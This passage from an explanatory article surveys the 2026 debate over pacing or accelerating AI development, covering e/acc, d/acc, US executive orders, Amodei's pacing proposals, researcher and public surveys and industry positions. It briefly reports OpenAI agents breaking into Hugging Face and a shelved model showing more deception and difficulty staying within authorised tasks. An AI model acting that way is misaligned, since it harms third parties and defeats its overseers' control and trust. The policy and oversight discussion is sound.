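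The example suggests that markets and courts may make companies too slow to release ordinary products and too quick to release potentially catastrophic ones, although Nordhaus's figure is an average for past inventions and real companies also care about their reputations. Andreessen's evidence therefore supports complaints about excessive caution over everyday uses of AI, but weakens the claim that companies can be left to decide how fast to develop the most advanced systems.

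Competition makes the second problem worse, since a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs one of the competitors, expected the commercial race to make it harder to focus on the risk of AI systems acting against their makers' wishes. He wrote that "the only solution is legislation". Lockwood, who quotes the passage on a personal website, adds that companies have little financial incentive to be more deliberate about safety.

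Defenders of markets can answer that regulators lack information too, and that large companies often shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. They can also propose compulsory insurance, so that a company's assets no longer limit the damages it can pay. These are good points about harms common enough for insurers to price, but insurers have no past cases from which to price the loss of human control over AI, and could not pay for it either.

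### Growth and intelligence as ends

In May 2022, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the first responses mixed approval, criticism and bafflement. The name is a play on effective altruism, the movement whose forum later hosted the debate about a pause. Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

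That July, Jezos set out the reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures energy from its surroundings and preserves and copies its own form. (Jezos takes this idea, called dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England.)
2. Futures in which matter captures more energy, and turns it into entropy, are therefore exponentially more probable.
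3. Evolution, intelligence and capitalism are all examples of this process.
4. Competition among many varied approaches adapts better than control from the top, because controllers have poor information and rely on simple models.
5. People should therefore help the process along.

The first four steps are factual claims, while the fifth is about what people should do. Jezos gets to it by calling the thermodynamic tendency the "will of the universe". But a probable future isn't necessarily a good one. To illustrate this, a reader commenting on the post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

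Thermodynamics doesn't settle the question of speed either, because it describes the direction in which a process tends to go, not how fast it should get there. The second step is also in tension with the movement's purpose. If the universe favours growth exponentially, growth should hardly need a movement to defend it. The tendency is weaker than Jezos suggests if a few regulators can hold it back.

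The fourth step is more plausible, and it doesn't depend on the physics. Jezos supports it with Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. A society that allows many experiments will probably find more good ideas than one that allows few. But such selection works because the failures disappear while the rest of the population survives, so it gives no protection against one experiment that destroys everyone. Frontier AI also has less variety than Jezos assumes, since only a handful of companies can pay for the largest training runs, and they use similar methods.

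Jezos values intelligence whether or not it is human. The *Notes* profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos expects consciousness to need non-biological bodies to spread to the stars. Jezos regards the replacement of humanity by AI as a possible success, and so may not share a premise with people who fear it. Jezos does care whether the successors are conscious, but thinks that unconscious ones would lose out in evolution. In *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor called this a central crux. Jezos offers no evidence for this factual claim. If it is wrong, the process Jezos wants to speed up could end with no conscious beings left.

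Andreessen lists Jezos among the "patron saints" of his manifesto and endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". But his values are much more conventional than Jezos's. He says machines work for people and looks forward to a human population of 50 billion or more. Evidence that AI was likely to kill people would count against acceleration by his own standards, so his case depends mostly on factual claims.

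He reasons that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, so lasting growth has to come from technology. Without it, he argues, societies fight over what they have and eventually collapse. The rise in living standards since the eighteenth century supports much of this. But his conclusion is about technology as a whole, and a society can restrain one technology while others keep advancing.

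Andreessen answers with the history of nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should prove a technology safe before using it, for preventing the widespread use of civilian reactors, and calls this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. The example shows why people worry about open-ended restraints, since a society can forgo a useful technology for decades. But it doesn't show that restraint leads to general stagnation, because computing advanced enormously over the same period.

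Andreessen's claim about central control has a similar gap. He argues that central planning fails because an economy is too complex for anyone to manage, but limiting a few very large training runs would require much less information than planning an economy. A state might still use the powers it gained for other purposes.

Andreessen gives the least support to the claim his argument most depends on, that humans "will always be the masters of technology". He writes that people's fears are unwarranted, and he lists "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology without considering whether any of the risks might be real. The manifesto will encourage readers who already believe that people will keep control of AI, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

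### Speed, deregulation and US policy

Wanting AI to go faster is different from opposing rules that would slow it down. Jezos wants to bring the future forward, and would presumably be disappointed if an unregulated market moved slowly. Reason, by contrast, objected to the bans and penalties in the Sanders bill, and someone can share those objections while being content with whatever pace developers choose. Belrose went further and opposed any pause, but she thought AI was dangerous and expected a pause to make things worse.

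Andreessen's manifesto contains both a case for accelerating technology and a case against government interference, without reconciling them. If the market already finds the best speed, there is no need for "deliberate propulsion". The two positions also conflict over public money and special permits for AI, which a consistent accelerationist should welcome and a consistent opponent of government interference should object to.

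The US government under President Donald Trump has acted both to speed up AI and to slow it down. The official page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists the orders through June 2026, and the table sorts the main measures by how they affect speed.

| Date | Measure | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI | Removes rules |
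| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, with orders on federal permits for data centres and on exports of American AI | Promotes growth |
| November 2025 | Genesis Mission, to accelerate scientific discovery with AI | Promotes growth |
| December 2025 | Order against state AI laws | Removes rules |
| June 2026 | Order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release | Adds a light check |
| September 2026 | Accord with AI company leaders on internal and external reviews | Adds a light check |

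The January 2025 order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's "global AI dominance" (Benton Institute, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*). *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes it as an instruction to end everything the previous administration had done to regulate advanced models. But no federal rule had capped the size or speed of training, so the order probably had little direct effect on research. The December order dealt with the states, where more rules were on the way. Since 2016, California had passed more AI regulations than any other state, according to *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (The Markup, 2025).

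Faster permits for data centres probably matter more, because they affect the supply of compute. But companies were already building rapidly before 2025, so it is hard to say how much of the later growth is due to the government.

In 2026 the administration became somewhat more cautious. Trump postponed one version of the June order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reports. The version he signed less than two weeks later cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still says in its opening that the country will "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

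The order also directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). That fits the view that existing law is enough, since prosecuting misuse leaves developers free to set their own pace. In September, Trump described the accord on reviews as a way for companies to "self-police", in the words of Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

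Trump still favoured speed. Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 he said only "foolish" leaders would say no to what he calls "Super Intelligence". By then AI data centres had become deeply unpopular with Americans. Federal orders can shorten federal reviews, but many projects also need local permits, and local officials answer to the people who live nearby.

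## Positions between stopping and racing

Someone who rejects both a halt and a race can try to change the order in which technologies arrive, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. They can also try to slow the most advanced AI without stopping it, an approach called pacing that the heads of AI companies came to support only in 2026.

### Protective technology first

Bostrom introduced differential technological development in *Existential Risks*, a paper on the ways humanity might die out. He doubted that anyone could keep people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how soon each technology arrived. He recommended delaying dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many states could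 build weapons with it.

This rule doesn't always favour slower AI. Bostrom thought superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology could not help them control superintelligence. Someone who feared AI more than any other technology could use the same rule to argue that AI should come last.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but thought that some kinds of technology improve the world far more reliably than others and that pursuing profit doesn't automatically favour those kinds. He called his alternative "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

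Buterin wants to speed up the development of technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving a central authority more power. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software, and tools that help readers spot false claims. He favours much more caution with superintelligent AI. In *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), he suggested that, if legal liability proved too weak, the world should be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

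The two rules can give different answers. A worldwide system for watching biology laboratories would satisfy Bostrom's rule if it lowered the risk of a pandemic, but it might fail Buterin's because whoever ran the system could misuse it.

Both rules are hard to apply to a method that makes AI safer and more capable at once. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then rewards the first model for answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method because it lets people teach a model a goal that they can recognise but can't write down.

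The method was also very good for business. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The new models were more truthful and produced less toxic text. OpenAI used the same method to make ChatGPT.

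Bostrom's rule then depends on which kind of work the method speeds up more. Suppose a dangerous model is 60 months away and the safety work it requires will take 72 months, so protection arrives 12 months late. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible effects of a new method.

| | Danger arrives after | Protection arrives after | Protection is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 60 months | 72 months | 12 months |
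| It saves 12 months of safety work and 6 of capability work | 54 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| It saves 12 months of safety work and 18 of capability work | 42 months | 60 months | 18 months |

Nobody can measure these savings in advance, and people still disagree about them in the case of human feedback. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, argued in 2023 that it had done more good than harm, partly because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. Buterin's rule is no easier to apply, since a more obedient model helps both a defender checking software and an attacker trying to break in.

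Changing the order in which technologies are developed works better for those that are clearly separate from frontier AI, such as air filters. Anyone with money can speed these up without permission. But delaying a dangerous technology requires someone who can make its developers wait, which is also the difficulty with a pause.

### Institutions before speed

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the debate pays too much attention to what models can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't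 assume it will lead to superintelligence.

They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Their view is close to Buterin's but relies more on institutions than on inventions. If they are right, slowing research would achieve less than its supporters hope, because people already take years to change how they work.

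That is more convincing for AI's benefits than for its dangers. A hospital has to reorganise itself before AI can improve its treatments, but OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone having to adopt anything first. Resilience would still have limited the damage. But institutions take time to reform, so someone could accept nearly everything these three researchers recommend and also want slower research.

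### The idea of pacing

According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" at OpenAI, where she helped lead work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). The employees' letter of July 2026 then made the term popular. The letter's signatories included 394 people from OpenAI, among them its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also signed.

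*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't ask any company to slow down. The signatories wanted the option of gaining time, so even someone undecided about using it could sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government got involved.

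In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as adjusting the speed of AI development, going faster while people are comfortable with security and resilience and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Leicht prefers pacing to a pause, after which everyone might resume in a worse position, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to make the idea more specific in two essays. In September, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network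 of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He agreed that a pause in 2023 would have been premature, but he now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment.

### Three steps

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give an outside team, such as one from METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during and after training. They would not restrain companies directly, but companies have more reason to slow down if they can tell that their rivals are doing the same. Anthropic committed to this step and asked governments to require it of other companies.

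Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a good objection to relying on evaluators alone, because they can't make a company keep its promises. They can still expose a broken promise, which may matter to the company's employees and customers.

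**Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This step would restrain capabilities directly, and the embedded evaluators would check compliance. No such agreement binds any company yet. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law, for example, often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back a product.

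An article from the Toda Peace Institute, replying to an earlier Amodei essay, argues that governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies if the risks are as large as he says. It recommends a United Nations process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems.

**Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei doesn't say what these agreements would restrict or who would inspect. In his second essay, he praised a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't commit either country to slow down.

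### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei wants a law because a single unsafe company could endanger everyone, even if most companies behave safely. The table shows what each principle would do and what existed in early December 2026.

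| Principle | What it would restrain | Who would check | Who is bound already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Nothing directly: companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | The company, with sensitive details going to evaluators or regulators | Large developers in part, under a California law on safety plans and incident reports |
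| Testing and auditing | Release, training or internal use, if the government found the risk unacceptable | Government agencies or testers they license | Nobody: the federal review of new models is voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Outside evaluators with access much like an employee's | Anthropic, by its own promise |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | The use of a much more capable model to improve later ones, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | A qualified agency, which could lengthen the wait | Anthropic, by its own 14-day experiment |
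| Pacing the frontier | Training or deployment past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Presumably the same agencies | Nobody |

The power to block a model is the strongest part of the plan, since it covers a company's own use of a model as well as its sale. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports the power but doubts that a process can remove disputes, because he thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgments (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He would still rather trust a government than the companies with those judgments.

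David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, criticised a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in Anthropic's proposals because it might affect smaller developers. A training run of that size costs about $22 million, so the threshold alone could cover such companies. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) points out that Anthropic's June framework adds a second condition: a company must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This condition would exclude most small developers, unless Congress dropped it.

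Amodei wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. He also wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. A bill like this may have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation that passes.

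### What a waiting period delays

The speed limit is the most specific of the five principles. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors, which then build their own, without any human intervention or understanding. He doesn't want to forbid all use of AI in AI research, because companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between these two extremes.

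A wait of 90 days delays progress by less than 90 days, because people and older models continue their research in the meantime. Suppose that a new model makes research *r* times as fast as before, and that the company waits *w* days before using it. The work done during the wait would have taken *w*/*r* days with the new model's help, so the company loses

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets research back 30 days and a 14-day wait sets it back about five. If the model doubles the speed, the delays are 45 and seven days. The delay is therefore longest when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when people most need time to examine it. These delays add up over successive models.

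Using a more detailed model, Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to the policy throughout. These are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, the group also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

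By the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Ortutay reports that Amodei called the delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a competitor while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives, since the company's other research continues.

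Anthropic's 14-day wait also changes the order of research. During the wait, staff may use the new model for safety and alignment work if the company considers it safe to use internally. This is differential development on a small scale, and it raises the same difficulty as human feedback, because someone has to decide whether making models more reliable counts as safety or capability work. A company in a hurry will be tempted to call it safety.

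### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei calls for slowing down but also says that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether these positions are consistent depends on what kind of pause he means.

His main worry about a pause is that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months and China continues at its present speed. If American companies stop, China catches up after nine months. If they continue at three-quarters of their present speed, the lead lasts 36 months, during which they make 27 months' worth of progress. Either way, they can delay their work by nine months before China catches up.

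This worry therefore counts against any slowdown that uses up the whole lead, and no more against a short pause than against pacing. Pacing has other advantages over a pause, since researchers continue to get better models to study and companies can adjust their speed as they learn. But a pause keeps more dangerous models from being built in the meantime, and it is easier to check. An inspector only has to find out whether a large training run is happening, while pacing requires people to agree on what a model can do and whether safety has kept up.

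Amodei can't easily call a domestic pause infeasible, because he wants the government to be able to block training and internal deployment, and a government that could block one company could block them all. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These views are consistent with his rejection of a halt if he is ruling out only an indefinite or worldwide one, but not if he is ruling out temporary halts too.

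Gaining as much time as Amodei wants is harder. He would like an extra year or two, which is longer than most of his estimates of America's lead over China. If the lead is nine months, a two-year delay would leave American companies 15 months behind unless something slowed China too. Amodei proposes strong controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, a block on China's remote use of data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Whether these measures could make up 15 months is uncertain.

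Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan also relies on the American lead, but it uses up some of that lead at the start to try to get an agreement.

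### Mowshowitz's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, agrees with much of what Amodei would put into law, including letting states go further. He also agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But he objects to the belief behind Amodei's plan, which is that the risks can be "very small" if people make the right choices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it.

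Mowshowitz grants that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. But that is weak evidence about systems far more capable than people, and Amodei's strategy depends on good practice making those systems safe. If it can, it makes sense for a careful company to lead the field, but otherwise a careful leader only brings the danger closer.

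The same disagreement applies to Amodei's "race to the top". He says that when a responsible practice attracts new employees to Anthropic, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that being ahead strengthens this influence but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is encouraging two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

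Some evidence supports Amodei's side. On the day his first essay appeared, Sam Altman replied that giving evaluators such access was "a great idea, and we will do the same", as Manton Reece noted in the blog post *Pacing the Frontier*. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than holding back its best model, so Altman's promise is weak evidence that rivals would copy a more demanding restraint.

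Mowshowitz's later post, *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), extends the criticism to other companies. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI to keep AI under human control through steady improvements in alignment and monitoring. The proposal would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. Amodei's fifth principle has a similar gap, since someone would still have to decide how much extra safety a given gain in capability requires.

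### What companies have done

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A law on pacing would need such measurements, and outsiders could hardly have made this one from public information. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring, in addition to dozens it had already reassigned.

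Evaluators also depend on employees who will speak to them frankly. OpenAI has since fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it suggests that evaluators may need more than access to a company's offices and data.

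The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more companies but requires less of them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI companies agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the framework legal force. For now it is only "morally binding" (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026).

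Amodei counts the accord as support for steps like his evaluators. That is fair for auditing, but controls and audits slow a company down only if someone acts on the results. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

OpenAI's leaders began talking about slowing down before Amodei's first essay appeared. Pachocki wrote in early September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack and was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. But Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to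 weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Its support for voluntary evaluators therefore doesn't show that it would accept compulsory ones.

OpenAI's most expensive act of restraint was probably its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

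The decision shows that a company can hold back a nearly finished product in the middle of a race. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself, and no outside body could have forced it to wait. The delay for customers was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

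## How opinion divides, and the dispute over motives

In the autumn of 2023, 35 percent of AI researchers wanted AI to progress more slowly and 38 percent wanted it to go faster. These figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Katja Grace, who led the survey, also wrote the 2022 essay urging people to consider slowing AI down.

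### Researchers

Participants in the survey said which speed of AI progress worldwide, over the following five years, would leave them "most optimistic for humanity's future". Five percent chose much slower, 30 percent somewhat slower, 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent somewhat faster and 16 percent much faster. About 15 percent of the people contacted took part, and most questions went to only some participants.

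Participants had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so fear of a less careful rival pulling ahead doesn't explain why some rejected a slower pace. Some of them also thought AI could be dangerous. In the same survey, 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in that group, about 23 percent of researchers saw that much danger and still didn't prefer a slower pace. More safety research had much wider support. The share who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023, according to the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

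These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because "current speed" meant something different in 2023. Participants thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but it took three. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician has since presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, that used an unreleased version of Claude.

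A larger survey followed in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 replies from people who had posted AI papers online, about 4 percent of the 99,516 invited. Only 9 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 percent saw more benefits than risks and 33 percent thought the two were roughly equal. These figures don't show how fast the respondents wanted AI to develop, since someone who expects great benefits from AI can still want it to arrive more slowly.

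O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for treating researchers as forecasters and asking them for the probability of extinction. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Existential risk was named by 3 percent and malicious use by 11 percent. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, which overlaps with existential risk.

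This is good evidence that extinction wasn't most researchers' main concern in 2024, but weaker evidence of what they thought about slowing down. Someone can worry most about fraud, put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, and think that is high enough to justify a delay. The two surveys are compatible, since their different wording brings out different parts of the same opinion.

Opinion may have moved by November 2026. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, well above the 35 percent of 2023. The events of the summer could easily account for a change. But the 2023 question was about AI progress worldwide, while the new result concerns frontier development and combines answers favouring slowing and stopping. Some of the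 increase probably comes from these differences rather than from researchers changing their minds.

### The public

Americans are more worried about the pace of AI development than researchers were in 2023, and a smaller share want it to go faster. The best recent evidence comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans say AI is developing too quickly.

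In a poll that month for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator, 1,502 registered voters answered a similar question (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Two older polls were about particular restraints. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter, the research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause. The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI in autumn 2025, when it was gathering support for its proposed ban.

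| What Americans considered | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The speed of AI development (Labow) | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | 64% too fast, about a quarter about right, 8% too slow |
| The speed of AI development (Gold) | 1,502 registered voters, September 2026 | Half said too fast |
| A pause on some AI research (Rethink Priorities) | 2,444 adults, April 2023 | 51% for, 25% against |
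| Superhuman AI (Future of Life Institute) | 2,000 adults, autumn 2025 | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |

The polling company YouGov found 58 to 61 percent support for a pause in 2023, several points more than Rethink Priorities found. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the gap. A majority supported a pause in both organizations' polling, but a legislator can't tell from that how long the pause should be or what it should cover.

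Poll results differ depending on whether people are asked about stopping AI or about forbidding superhuman AI until it is safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, while the Future of Life Institute's respondents favoured what amounts to a conditional ban. These results probably don't conflict, because "AI" includes products that people already use, while superhuman AI is something they don't have and may not want. The institute also attached a condition that is hard to object to, and it counted people who wanted to wait together with people who wanted a permanent ban. Both sides can therefore cite polls honestly, campaigners to show majority support for a ban and opponents to show that the public doesn't want to stop AI.

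People can think AI is moving too fast without caring much about it. Gold reports that when voters in the September poll said which of 13 issues they cared about, AI came last. Politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues, although data centres became prominent in some midterm races.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown. But the poll asked people to rate each goal separately, so it doesn't show how many would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for more control.

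### The heads of the companies

Industry leaders split over Amodei's plan for pacing when he published it in September 2026. The table gives their positions and reasons as Huamani (2026) described them that month in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*.

| Leader | Position on a coordinated slowdown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | For, with government help and eventually other countries | Work on preventing risks needs time to catch up |
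| Sam Altman, OpenAI | For, though progress would remain rapid | Safety work has "significant costs" in speed, and they are worth paying |
| Elon Musk, xAI | For; competitors should test one another's models | Officials lack the technical knowledge, and rivals have a reason to find faults |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | For, with the details still to settle | The moment is critical; a standards body should test models for threats to national security |
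| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | For deliberate pacing, against control by a few firms | AI must stay under human control, and academics and other countries need a say |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company already has the responsibility, the incentive and the legal liability to train safely |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces are enough, so no new laws are needed |

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Zuckerberg accepts that a company should go no faster than it can train its models safely, and Huang thinks a company should pace itself until it is confident in its product. But both deny that anyone else needs to make it do so. Zuckerberg relies on liability, which works poorly for a disaster that would cost more than the company owns. Huang's test is whether the market would appreciate the product, but a model can also harm people who didn't buy it. Hugging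 Face, for example, had no part in the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked it.

The supporters would leave much of the control inside the industry. Musk wants competitors to have a week or two to review each new model. Hassabis proposes a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves, and expects that the industry would need to pay for it. Industry funding would attract skilled staff and provide enough compute for large tests, but it would also make the inspectors dependent on the companies they inspect, which is close to what Nadella objects to.

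Nadella's colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, shares the aim of developing advanced AI safely. His complaint is instead that Anthropic treats Claude too much like a person, which he thinks makes the risks worse. Whether he is right has little bearing on how fast AI research should go.

### Employees

The people who train the models have said less in public, and what they have said is easy to overstate. Those who signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked only for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. We can't infer the views of colleagues who didn't sign, since they may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never read it.

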